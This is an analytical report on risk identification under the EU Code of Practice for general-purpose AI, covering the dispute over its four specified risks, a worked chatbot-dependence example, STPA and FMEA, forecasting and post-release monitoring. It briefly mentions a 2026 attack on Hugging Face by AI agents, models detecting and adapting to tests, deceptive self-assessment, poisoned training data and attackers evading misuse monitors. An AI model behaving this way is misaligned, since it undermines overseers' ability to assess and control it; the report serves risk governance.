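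The safeguards and timeline estimates that a Framework must contain also depend on tiers. The AI Office therefore gets a timeline estimate for cyber offence from every signatory, but may get none for discrimination.

### Likelihood against severity

Critics first attacked the evidence for the list. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, objected that the first draft focused on "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" at the expense of risks to fundamental rights that are already evident (CDT, 2024). Hugging Face staff called CBRN a remote concern and loss of control speculative, with no clear definition or account of how the harm would occur. They thought manipulation depended too much on context for evaluations of the model alone to be useful.

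Hugging Face staff expected most large-scale harm to come from companies deploying immature AI too widely. One of their examples is a failure in AI-generated code that causes an outage like the one in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Another is a model that summarises people's histories for decisions on unemployment benefit. Neither example fits any of the four specified risks.

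The defence of requiring these four assessments starts from severity. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so an unlikely harm can outweigh a common one. For example, if an attack that would kill a million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year, its expected toll is 100 deaths a year, and any lessons from a first attack would come only after those million people had died. The Code's recitals also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data.

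A sceptic can reply that nobody knows whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, and that multiplying a guess by an enormous number can justify anything. That is a good reason not to treat the estimate as a finding, but a weaker reason to leave the risk off the list, since developers list a risk in order to find out more about it. Hugging Face staff raised a more damaging objection, which the precautionary principle doesn't address. They feared that developers would put most of their effort into the named categories and too little into better-evidenced harms.

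The evidence has also changed since December 2024. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI models was far from a catastrophe, but it makes it difficult to keep describing loss of control as a risk without a mechanism. The attack is not evidence about CBRN risk, where the case for mandatory assessment still depends on severity. Severity is a weaker reason for requiring assessment of manipulation but not discrimination, because both can do gradual harm and affect millions of people.

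### Fundamental rights in the Act

Another objection is that the Act doesn't permit such a narrow list. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights and that Recital 110 mentions bias, discrimination and privacy. None of these was among the four selected risks. Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act, including members of the European Parliament, protested to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025). They wrote that the draft made assessing risks to rights and democracy "entirely voluntary", which "was never the intention" of the agreement between the EU institutions. They called this reinterpretation dangerous and undemocratic.

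Defenders can cite the same recital, which says that international approaches have drawn attention to CBRN risks, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control. The Code also borrows some of the recital's wording, including the phrase about barriers to entry. But the recital lists bias, discrimination, disinformation and privacy in the same sentence, so while it is a good reason to include the four risks, it doesn't justify leaving discrimination out.

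The chairs' other argument is that the selected risks are more specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues question whether manipulation or discrimination should have to come from the most advanced models to count as systemic, since many kinds of model can cause either. They are criticising the Act, but their question is also awkward for the Code, because manipulation stayed on the list and discrimination didn't. The most likely justification is that more capable models are better at manipulation, whereas the evidence on whether bias grows with capability is mixed. That is a defensible judgement about the evidence, but the Act didn't require it, and new research on bias could overturn it.

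Even in March, signatories had to select any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, so the charge that rights had become "entirely voluntary" was overstated. It is even less accurate for the final text, which requires signatories to consider discrimination, privacy and democratic processes, and to describe in their Model Reports how they searched for such risks. The charge is still partly right because the developer decides whether a risk to rights is systemic, even though a "yes" means more work for it. The developer has no such choice with the four specified risks.

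Academic work supports a wider list of candidate risks. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* reviewed 86 papers and identified 13 categories, including structural discrimination, environmental harm and loss of control. However, the number of categories reflects what researchers have written about and gives little guidance on which risks every developer should have to assess.

### Leaving risks to other laws

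Civil society groups replied to the chairs' appeal to the GDPR, the DSA and the rest of the AI Act in CDT's *Joint Letter CSO CoP* (2025). They argued that the Act requires developers to assess all systemic risks "regardless of the existence of legal duties placed on others". They added that leaving some risks out of the Code could mislead developers about what their models might do and what the law requires.

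The groups have the stronger legal argument. Article 55 contains no exception for risks that another statute also covers. Cyberattacks are illegal too, and nobody proposed to drop cyber offence for that reason. The chairs' argument is stronger on practical grounds. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on the job, the applicants and how the employer uses the scores, all of which an employer can observe more easily than a model developer can. Even Hugging Face's staff, who considered discrimination better grounded than most of the first draft's categories, doubted how far anyone could tie it to measurable features of a model outside a particular use. But if a bias originates in the model and spreads to hundreds of products, the developer is best placed to find the common cause, because each employer sees only its own applicants.

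As for misleading developers, the preamble to the March draft stated that a gap in the Code "does not absolve" them of their responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The final Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A safety team that plans its tests from Appendix 1.4 might miss these statements, though a careful legal department would notice them.

### Influence and burden

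Hugging Face staff suspected that the list reflected what large developers were already willing to do. Several of those companies had published safety frameworks on the same topics, which made those topics easier to agree on. In the staff's view, this disadvantaged smaller developers and outsiders, who had to work with categories that a few companies had chosen and measured without independent scrutiny. The December draft gives the suspicion some support, because one of its practical considerations was whether developers, scientists or others had already shown that they could assess aspects of the risk. The civil society letter also notes that the chairs' explainer on the draft cited company frameworks.

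It is reasonable to require an assessment only where someone knows how to carry it out, and a method can be sound even if a company devised it. But the condition favours risks that already have tests. If no developer has studied a harm, it stays off the compulsory list, and developers then have less reason to study it. The chairs' alternative was to leave room for developers to add risks as methods improve. They wrote in March that this would avoid locking in "an inappropriately small set" of risks while so much was uncertain.

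There was also pressure to reduce the requirements on AI companies. Tech Policy Press reports that at a workshop on the March draft, held under a rule of anonymity, a participant said this was needed so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. On this view, even a list of risks to consider is a burden, since categories as broad as "the environment" or "democratic processes" could generate endless paperwork about harms that one developer can barely influence. The Code partly addresses this concern by making the depth of assessment proportionate to the risk, so a signatory can cover a remote possibility briefly if it can explain why. Shortening the list further would save little of that work and would remove the main prompt for developers to look beyond the four risks they already expect to find.

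## How a developer identifies further risks

Every signatory's list starts with the four specified risks. To identify others, the developer follows three steps under Measure 2.1(1): (a) compile a list of risks that might be systemic, (b) analyse their nature and sources, and (c) decide which of them are systemic. The developer will usually prepare scenarios and tests for a danger to privacy or mental health only if it has found that danger and judged it systemic.

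The Code lists the information that goes into this search but prescribes no method, minimum number of entries or standard of proof. The following case, including its figures, is invented to illustrate the steps. A developer is about to release a conversational model with a lifelike voice and a memory that lasts for months. It will run the model in its own app and sell access to companies that make companion apps. Some people will talk to the model for hours a day, and the developer has to work out whether the harm to their mental health is a systemic risk.

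### Compiling the list

In step (a), the developer works through the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1. Samwald and colleagues require it to take three kinds of information into account:

- information that isn't tied to one model, such as research literature, incident databases, forecasts and interviews;
- information about the model and similar models, including monitoring after release, serious incidents and near misses;
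- relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel or other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

Measure 3.1 describes how to gather model-independent information about risks that a signatory has already identified, but step (a) needs the same information to identify them. In practice, the signatory can start with a wide, shallow search, then search more deeply for each risk that remains on the list. Much of this work can happen before the model exists. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that only measurements on the model itself and open-ended testing have to wait for training.

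"Public mental health" is among the Code's examples, so the developer in the invented case can't overlook the subject. But the phrase doesn't describe a harm that anyone could test. The team interviews psychiatrists and heavy users of its previous model and reads through complaints. It also checks its incident files, which should already contain the worst cases, because a signatory has 15 days to report serious harm to someone's mental health once it knows that its model was involved. The files contain one near miss, in which the previous model gave a suicidal user a dangerous reply and a relative stepped in. The team finds nothing relevant from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel and notes the date on which it looked. It then writes two entries:

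- Dependence: heavy users withdraw from other people, and their depression or anxiety gets worse.
- Harmful replies in a crisis: a user tells the model about suicidal thoughts and gets an answer that increases the danger.

The record from step (a) is a list of entries, including ones that look weak. Each entry gives a harm, the people who suffer it, roughly how it comes about and the evidence for it.

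The Code doesn't say who must take part. A recital mentions engaging "expert or lay representatives" of civil society, academia and other groups, and Measure 3.1 offers expert panels and community consultations as possible methods. For these two entries the developer would want clinicians, heavy users and their relatives, the companion-app companies, the engineers who know what the memory stores, and its own support staff. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "unknown knowns" for risks that people understand, at least implicitly, but haven't recognised as risks. For example, support staff who have read hundreds of distressed messages may know about dependence long before the safety team records it as a risk.

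A common way for step (a) to fail is anchoring, where a team begins with the four specified risks and fills its list with variants of them. Public tools can encourage this. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) sorts 19 public benchmarks into the four specified risks and rates 18 models on them. This is a sensible way to make test evidence traceable, but a team that started from the dashboard would find no category for dependence or discrimination. One remedy is to start with the people who might be harmed. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) does this with real incidents, first describing who each one affected and then working out the harms. The team can compare its list with the specified risks at the end.

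### Analysing nature and sources

In step (b), the developer uses the lists in Appendices 1.2 and 1.3 to work out what kind of risk each entry is and what gives rise to it. The developer then writes a short profile of each risk, including the evidence and any gaps. This step needs specialists in the harm and engineers who know the model, preferably working together. For example, assessing the risk to someone with delusions may take both an engineer who knows that the model can remember past conversations and a psychiatrist who knows why that matters.

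Dependence grows with the number of users, develops slowly and may be hard to reverse. The likely sources are the model's skill at adapting to each person, its tendency to tell people what they want to hear, its long memory and the number of lonely users. The hardest part of the profile is deciding whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. On the most workable reading, this means that the risk is significantly higher with the most advanced models than with weaker ones. To test this, the developer runs a trial under clinical supervision, randomly assigning 1,000 volunteers to the new model and 1,000 to an older, weaker one. After eight weeks, 12 people in the first group and 5 in the second meet the clinicians' criterion for harmful dependence.

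If 2 million people in the EU became heavy users, those rates would mean 24,000 cases with the new model and 10,000 with the old one. But the trial is too small to rule out chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the rates runs from slightly below zero to about 1.5 percentage points.

Clinicians write 1,000 test conversations to check how the models reply to people in a crisis. The new model gives a harmful reply in 2 of them, and the old model does so in 9. The new model would cause more harm only if people in a crisis turned to it more than 4.5 times as often as to the old one.

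Step (b) often fails when a team examines each source separately. Memory, an agreeable manner and use by lonely people are each acceptable alone, but the combination may be harmful. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 sources, which makes 666 possible pairs and 7,770 groups of three. No team can study them all, so someone has to choose which combinations to examine. A team can also go wrong by treating the six contributing characteristics in Appendix 1.2 as a score. Dependence on a chatbot would score low on speed and on harm from a few actors, but 24,000 cases would still be a large problem.

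### Deciding which risks are systemic

In step (c), the developer checks each profile against the three conditions of the definition and decides whether it describes a systemic risk. If it does, the developer must write scenarios, run tests and set acceptance criteria, possibly just before a launch, so the person who decides should not be the person who has to ship the product. The Code supports this separation in Measure 8.1, which presumes that a signatory has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive in charge of supporting and monitoring risk management, including conducting risk assessments, isn't also responsible for research or product development.

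The developer in the example judges dependence to be systemic, for now. The mechanism is plausible and depends on conversational ability, and the best estimate is that the new model more than doubles the rate. Companion apps would spread the same behaviour to many more people. Treatment costs and lost working days would affect the market even if only economic effects counted. Harmful crisis replies are not systemic on this evidence, because the new model is safer than the one it replaces. They are still a dangerous defect, which the developer should fix as part of ordinary product safety. A usable record might look like this:

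| | Dependence | Harmful replies in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Trial, interviews, complaints | Test conversations, one near miss |
| Comparison with weaker model | 12 against 5 per 1,000 users | 2 against 9 per 1,000 conversations |
| Main gap | Small trial; eight weeks is short | Unknown how often users in crisis turn to the model |
| Verdict | Systemic, provisional | Not systemic |
| Dissent | One adviser thinks the difference is chance | Two clinicians expect more people to rely on the new model |
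| Reopen if | A larger trial finds no difference | Crisis conversations rise more than fourfold |
| Next step | Write scenarios; plan a larger trial | Product safety team fixes and retests |

The AI Office automatically receives only part of this material. The Model Report must describe the search and its results, but the Code doesn't expressly require it to list the candidates that the signatory rejected. The signatory must also keep a record of its key decisions to show the AI Office on request. The rejected candidates are worth keeping on file in full. If a serious incident later involves harmful crisis replies, the developer can show what it knew and why it decided as it did, and the staff who reopen the case can build on the earlier work.

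A developer can most easily miss a real risk at step (c) by demanding too much evidence, for instance population-wide data on dependence, which can exist only after the harm has occurred. To reduce this danger, Campos and colleagues propose that developers should exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and should document their reasons. This is stricter than the Code because uncertainty keeps a risk in the assessment. However, the proposal doesn't change the legal definition of systemic risk, so a developer could follow it by continuing to track crisis replies without calling them systemic.

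Another mistake is to merge risks into a category too broad to test. If the developer had put everything under "effects on wellbeing", it might have measured average mood, which could rise because most users feel slightly better even while a small group becomes seriously ill. Splitting risks too finely can also hide them. A team could divide dependence by country, age group and app until every piece looked too small to have a significant impact. A reasonable entry covers one harm with one broad mechanism, across everyone it affects.

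### Looking beyond the familiar risks

The three steps can only sort risks that somebody has thought of. The easiest way to find more is to consult published taxonomies and repositories. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, designed a catalogue for general-purpose AI to be used as a checklist. It covers the model's whole life, from training data through testing and release to effects on society, and includes weaknesses in the safety measures themselves. They compare it with the AI Risk Repository, a directory that classifies risks by cause and subject area. General risk-management standards are less useful for finding specific risks. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, adapt two of them, the US NIST framework and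 ISO/IEC 23894, for developers of such models. Wisakanto and colleagues object that the underlying standards concentrate on organisational processes and tend to defer to developers' own priorities.

A checklist makes a team less likely to forget a known risk, but it does little to help the team find new ones. The team may also stop looking for risks once it has ticked every box. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that neither their catalogue nor anything derived from it is exhaustive.

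Wisakanto and colleagues offer a way to use a taxonomy for generating risks. Theirs divides the subject into capabilities, areas of knowledge, affordances and the parts of society where harm occurs. For each item, the team goes through three exercises:

1. Hold everything else fixed, raise the item to the highest level that is plausible for the system and look for harms that become possible. In the invented case, the team might imagine that the model remembers every conversation for ten years.
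2. Look for harm from success as well as from failure. A model that comforts people very well might draw them away from their friends, and one that comforts them badly might miss a suicidal hint.
3. Ask how the item might combine with others, such as a long memory with a talent for persuasion.

The method is designed for breadth over depth. Its designers prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This suits the identification stage, because the developer will study each chosen risk in detail later, but it would not suit an estimate that a release decision depends on.

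Experts can identify risks that are in no catalogue if the developer asks them properly. In an ordinary meeting, the first confident speaker tends to set the agenda. To avoid this, structured elicitation has each expert write a list alone. A facilitator then circulates the combined list without names, and the experts comment and add to it in further rounds. This resembles a Delphi survey, which Campos and colleagues suggest for the later task of estimating how much a model's abilities change the odds of an attack. But a Delphi survey usually moves towards agreement, which is the wrong aim when a team is looking for overlooked risks. If one psychiatrist out of twelve names a danger and can explain how it would come about, it should go on the list.

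In open-ended red-teaming, testers look for risks in the model itself by trying to make it behave dangerously, without limiting themselves to categories chosen beforehand. Campos and colleagues want both company staff and outsiders to do this, with enough time, access and expertise, and they want developers to promise not to suppress what outsiders find. Their example of a discovery that would change a risk assessment is long context, a model's ability to take in very large amounts of text at once. A developer may have assumed that a model can help with biological weapons only through what it learned in training. That assumption fails if a user can give the model a stack of specialist papers to work from. Reviewers examine the testers' findings in several rounds, each more thorough than the last. In the early rounds, they can use a fishbone diagram, which sorts the possible causes of an event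 into branches.

The Code also requires open-ended testing under Measure 3.2, to improve understanding of a risk that the signatory has already identified. A developer who reads this literally could therefore limit such testing to CBRN and cyber offence. However, any unexpected result would still count as "relevant information about the model" under step (a), so it is better to run some tests with no assigned risk and use the results to update the list of risks.

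Red-teaming can miss risks. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a failed attempt to produce dangerous behaviour doesn't prove that the model is incapable of it, and that capable models may detect a test and adapt to it. A tester who spends an afternoon with the model can find a bad reply to a user in crisis, but not a user's dependence on the model that takes months to develop.

### Hazard analysis from safety engineering

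Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants use formal methods to work out how a system could cause harm. AI researchers have taken an interest in two of these methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through a system part by part, or a process step by step, and write down how each part or step could fail, what the effect would be and what might cause the failure. They then score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes scales from 1 to 10 and a ranking by "risk priority number", which conventional FMEA calculates by multiplying the three scores.

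Suppose the conversational model has a monitor, a separate program that scans each conversation for signs of a crisis, interrupts the model and shows the user a helpline. The monitor might miss a suicidal message. If the analysts score that failure 10 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, multiplying the scores gives 240. The monitor might also interrupt someone who is writing a crime novel, and scores of 2, 6 and 2 give that failure 24. The missed message clearly deserves attention first. But a fatal failure that is very unlikely and easy to notice, with scores of 10, 1 and 2, gets only 20 and ranks below the interruption of the crime writer. Rare and severe harms matter a great deal for systemic risks, so a team should look at severity separately.

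STPA starts from a different view of accidents. In complex systems that rely on software, most of them begin with unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed, according to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026). The method has four stages, which Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, set out along these lines:

1. Define the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards, or dangerous states of the system, that could lead to them. Here the loss is a user's death or serious illness. One hazard is that a user in crisis keeps talking to the model and nobody who could help knows.
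2. Draw the control structure, which is a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back. The developer sets rules for app companies, the companies configure the monitor, and the monitor can interrupt the model. Logs and complaints travel in the other direction.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. For every action in the diagram, the analysts ask whether it could lead to a hazard if the controller fails to take it, takes it wrongly, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time.
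4. Work out why each unsafe action might occur. The answers are called loss scenarios.

In the third stage, the analysts might ask what happens if the monitor interrupts too late. In the fourth, they might find that the developer lets app companies adjust the monitor, and that one company would make it less sensitive because interruptions spoil role-play. The developer's staff would see only the number of interruptions. When it fell, they would conclude that crises had become rarer and move people to other work. Every component would have worked as intended, so an FMEA of the monitor could easily miss the problem.

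### What happened when researchers tried these methods on AI

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to text-to-image models at three points: preparing the training data, combining the model with others in a product, and use by artists. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who build or evaluate such models. Both methods uncovered some social and ethical risks, although neither was designed for them and the researchers lacked detailed information about the model. The six analyses took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours each, not counting the interviews and workshops. They were illustrations rather than full analyses, but a company that trains frontier models could put many times that effort into its own.

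*From Silos to Systems* tested STPA on three very different systems. These were a simple statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that doses insulin and a set of text-to-image tools. The main steps worked for all three, but needed changes to deal with opaque models and complex outputs. A more basic difficulty is that STPA was developed in fields such as aviation, where people agree on what an accident is. People disagree about whether a chatbot that becomes someone's closest companion has harmed them. STPA can accommodate such disputes to some extent because it defines a loss by what the people concerned value, not only by injury or damage, but the analysts still have to decide whose values count.

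*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on frontier AI. It applies STPA to a published sketch of a safety argument and finds human, organisational and technical causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one case, the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have reached similar results. The analysis also started from hazards in an earlier threat model. STPA therefore seems better at finding new routes to a known kind of harm than at finding new kinds of harm, so a developer would still need to search broadly first.

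Mylius reviewed frontier developers' published frameworks in 2025 and found mentions of expert workshops and internal discussion, but no systematic method of this kind. He answers the usual objection, cost, with a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service. Doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The benefit for systemic risks is less certain, because the pilot concerned the service's reliability, where an incident is easy to recognise.

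Language models may reduce the work STPA requires. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy compared with analyses by engineers and researchers. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to an automated STPA tool and found that automation introduces new hazards, including that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description. A developer might also use its own model to search for that model's risks. If the model tended to deceive, its assessment of loss-of-control risk would be unreliable, so people or an unrelated model should check its work.

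### When is a list complete enough?

No developer can show that it has found every risk. Gipiškis and colleagues call safety engineering at the leading edge "as much an art as it is a science" and say that absolute certainty is never achievable. Wisakanto and colleagues consider it impossible to list all the ways AI could cause harm. The Code calls for a structured process rather than a complete list, so the developer has to decide when to stop looking, and the AI Office has to judge whether it stopped too soon.

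A developer can reasonably stop looking for risks when new people using a different method no longer find any that would change a decision. To estimate roughly how many risks it has missed, it can borrow a technique that ecologists use to count animals. Two teams list risks without talking to each other. If one finds 30 risks, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18, or 40. Together the teams have found 36, which suggests that they have missed about four.

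The calculation assumes that the teams are independent and that every risk is equally easy to find, and neither assumption is likely to hold. Two teams that have read the same taxonomies will both find the well-known risks and miss the obscure ones, so the true number of missing risks is probably higher than the estimate. The estimate is still useful as a warning, since a developer that calculates that a dozen risks are missing should not treat its list as complete.

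A developer may also identify a possible risk but have too little evidence to tell whether it is real. In the invented case, the Code's precautionary recital supports continuing to list dependence as a risk, even though the trial result might be due to chance. The recital doesn't support keeping crisis replies on the list, because the developer has reasonable evidence that the new model is safer in that respect. The developer can use precaution to help resolve doubts about the facts, but not to loosen the legal definition of systemic risk.

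Almost all imaginable harms have little evidence behind them, so a developer needs a way to filter them. A sensible filter keeps a risk if specialists can describe a plausible mechanism and the harm, if real, would be large enough to meet the definition of systemic risk. The developer can assess such a risk briefly, as long as it states what evidence would settle whether the risk is real and when it will reassess it.

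Under the precautionary recital, signatories should also consider current adoption rates and the direction of research and development when they identify risks. At 2 million heavy users, the trial's best estimate implies 14,000 more cases of dependence than the older model would cause. If the number of heavy users doubled every year, the difference after two years would be 56,000. A developer that considered only its current users might decide that 14,000 additional cases were too few to have a significant impact on the market, and drop the risk even though the number could quadruple within two years.

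## The evidence that supports identified risks and scenarios

A developer needs figures on current use and a forecast of growth to predict how many people will depend on a chatbot in two years. It might need police reports to study fraud risks, and interviews with virologists to study biological weapons risks. Much of the information the Code requires a signatory to consider when identifying risks also supports its scenarios.

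A developer can list a risk once it has good reason to think the harm could happen. A scenario needs more evidence because it is a chain of steps, each of which has to be believable. For example, if an AI agent has already broken into a company's servers, the developer has evidence that agents can do this, but it still needs evidence on whether the same agent could shut down a power grid.

### Evidence that isn't tied to one model

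Measure 3.1 of the Code lists eight methods for gathering model-independent information. A signatory doesn't have to use all of them, but the breadth and depth of its search must suit the risk.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches | New kinds of misuse, such as criminals trading advice on a forum | Rumours, boasts and copied stories |
| Literature reviews | How a harm comes about and how large the effect is | Many studies test models that are already out of date |
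| Market analyses | What rival models can do, and so what a new one would add | Rivals' claims are hard to check |
| Reviews of training data | Signs of tampering, or dangerous material | A model can combine harmless facts in harmful ways |
| Incident data | That a chain of events can really happen | Nobody reports every case or counts the uses that went well |
| Forecasts of general trends | When a present obstacle may disappear | Trends break |
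| Expert interviews and panels | How hard a step is that nobody may safely test | Experts on a harm may not know the model, and they may share blind spots |
| Lay interviews, surveys and consultations | Effects on people who appear in no other data | People misremember, and often can't tell what caused a change |

A review of training data can be relevant to more than one model, even though a dataset usually belongs to a particular model. Developers collect much of their data from the same public web, so a text that someone planted to corrupt one model may have reached others too.

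A team can easily count the same evidence twice. A forum post about an AI-assisted theft may lead to a news story, a database entry and a paragraph in an academic paper, and a hurried team will record four sources for one event that may never have happened. Teams can avoid this by tracing each claim to its origin before giving it any weight.

Historical data can also reassure a team too much. If nobody has carried out a certain type of attack in 30 years, its annual probability could still be almost 10 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). That calculation also assumes that conditions have stayed the same, whereas the developer is asking whether its model will change them. For the rarest and most severe harms, past events therefore provide little evidence, and the developer has to rely more on experts and on tests of individual steps.

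### Similar models

The Code calls a model "similar" if the signatory assumes, from public or private information, that its capabilities, propensities and affordances are materially the same as those of the model being assessed. The similar model could be the signatory's own previous model, for which it has full records, or a competitor's, which it knows mainly from published reports and ordinary use.

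If last year's model could already write a working attack, this year's almost certainly can, unless new safeguards stop it. If last year's model failed, the new one may still succeed, so the developer has to test it.

The Code's examples of grounds for reassessing a Framework include a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, if it suggests that the signatory's own risks are no longer acceptable. Such an event is also an example of grounds for updating a Model Report, so one company's accident can create work for its competitors. A developer could try to avoid this work by arguing that its rival's model isn't similar, and the Code's definition of a similar model leaves some room for that argument. A fair comparison would focus on the factors that mattered in the incident. If the accident happened because agents worked for days with little supervision, any capable model that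 works under the same conditions is similar enough, regardless of how its developer trained it.

Evidence about competitors also matters for the "marginal-risk" clauses that some developers put in their Frameworks. Under such a clause, a developer might match a competitor that has advanced capabilities by releasing an unsafe model. *Dispatch from Brussels* (Maiziere, 2026) reports that the AI Office wants developers to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards on evidence and procedure. A press release about a competitor's benchmark scores would be unlikely to meet that standard.

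### Forecasts and timeline estimates

Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), a developer's Framework includes estimates of when its models will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far. These estimates can be date ranges or probability distributions, and the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates produced with other developers. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has published an example Framework that treats these estimates as part of risk assessment (METR, 2025).

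Suppose a developer's next cyber tier begins when a model can complete, without help, hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. Its best model can complete 10-hour tasks, so it is two doublings away. If the length of tasks its models can complete doubles every four months, the developer will reach the tier in eight months. If it doubles every seven months, the developer will reach it in 14. If the safeguards for that tier take ten months to build, the developer has four months to spare on the slower trend but should have started two months ago on the faster one. A single estimate, such as 11 months, would hide this difference. A developer should give the range and begin work on the safeguards, since starting early is a much smaller problem than reaching the tier without them.

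The estimate also affects which scenarios the developer writes. If a higher tier is likely within a year, the developer should already have scenarios for a model with the capabilities that tier describes.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction. Their forecasts included how well AI would do by 2025 on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts gave a probability of about 25 percent to the results that AI systems later achieved, and the superforecasters gave about 10 percent. For a gold-medal score at the Olympiad, the experts gave 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent.

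Both groups were too cautious about all four results, so a developer that relies on a similar panel should give more weight to early dates than the panel does. This evidence is limited, because an event with a probability of 2.3 percent should occur about once in 43 attempts, and the four results aren't independent, since the same surge in progress lies behind all of them. Measure 4.1 of the Code supports such a correction by requiring the safety margin to allow for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". To make the correction, a developer has to record forecasts that can be proved wrong and compare them with what happened.

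Even good forecasts of test scores would only cover what models will be able to do. A developer also has to know how many people would want to use that ability for harm and what would stop them. A forecaster could correctly predict when a model will pass a virology exam and still badly misjudge the risk of an epidemic.

#### Pooling forecasts

On 27 March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce discussed pooled forecasts. Pooling is attractive because individual errors partly cancel out. If each of five developers makes estimates with a typical error of 12 months, and the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of about five and a half months. But developers read the same papers and extrapolate from the same charts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the typical error only to 11 months. Adding people who use a different method therefore improves a pooled forecast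 more than adding another developer.

Developers also define their tiers differently, so five estimates for "the next cyber tier" may refer to five different things, and a pool would first need a common definition. Another obstacle is that each developer must estimate when it will reach the tier itself. That depends on its plans, which it would not want to share with competitors and which competition law may prevent it from sharing. The most practical arrangement is probably for a neutral body to ask when the first model from any developer will reach a defined level. Each developer can then work out privately how far ahead or behind it is.

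It is unclear whether signatories have gone beyond discussion. Neither Maiziere's nor CADE's summary of the Taskforce's July meeting mentions pooled forecasts.

### How people use the model

After release, a developer can observe what people do with its model. Measure 3.5 requires it to gather information that could show that a risk is no longer acceptable, and to make its best efforts to gather information for the timeline estimates. The Code lists 11 example methods, including user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-protecting analysis of logs. A developer that builds its own products on the model must also monitor the model in those products.

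At the Taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how usage analysis fits into this measure. According to Maiziere, the office expects it to supplement pre-release tests, not replace them, and to inform several stages of risk assessment. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* gives a similar account.

Tests show what a model can do under conditions the tester chose. Usage data show which of those abilities people use, how often, and for what. The data can also reveal errors in a developer's assumptions, which it has to explain in its Model Report. For instance, a developer might assume that people will use its model mainly for office work, then find that a tenth of conversations are about users' health. It would then have to reconsider risks it had dismissed because too few people seemed exposed to them.

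Misuse is much harder to count than ordinary use. A model might handle 100 million conversations a month, of which 1,000 are attempts to prepare a serious cyberattack. If an automated monitor catches 90 percent of those attempts and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent conversations, it will flag 900 real attempts and about 100,000 innocent conversations. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Staff could review a random sample of the flags to estimate how many are real, but that wouldn't show how many attempts the monitor missed.

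A fall in the number of flags is also hard to interpret, because safeguards may have discouraged attackers, or attackers may have learned to phrase their requests differently or moved to a model that nobody monitors. A developer that has released a model's parameters for anyone to download can't see most of the model's use.

The Code partly makes up for these weaknesses by requiring outside evaluation. Unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. They must also provide the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the written reasoning that the models produce before they answer. The evaluators can publish what they find, and a signatory can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. Outside evaluation matters because a developer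 has a commercial reason not to search thoroughly for problems in a model it is already selling.

Monitoring under Measure 3.5 starts only when a model goes on the market. The best-known incidents of 2026 happened in tests.

### Serious incidents and near misses

An incident is the strongest evidence that a chain of events can happen, but the developer can't reliably estimate from it how often those events will recur, because the developer rarely knows how many cases went unnoticed.

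Signatories have to track serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development. Besides doing their own monitoring, they must review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. According to a recital, they need a system for this in advance because the relevant information is often scattered, and the logs may have been overwritten by the time a developer hears of an incident.

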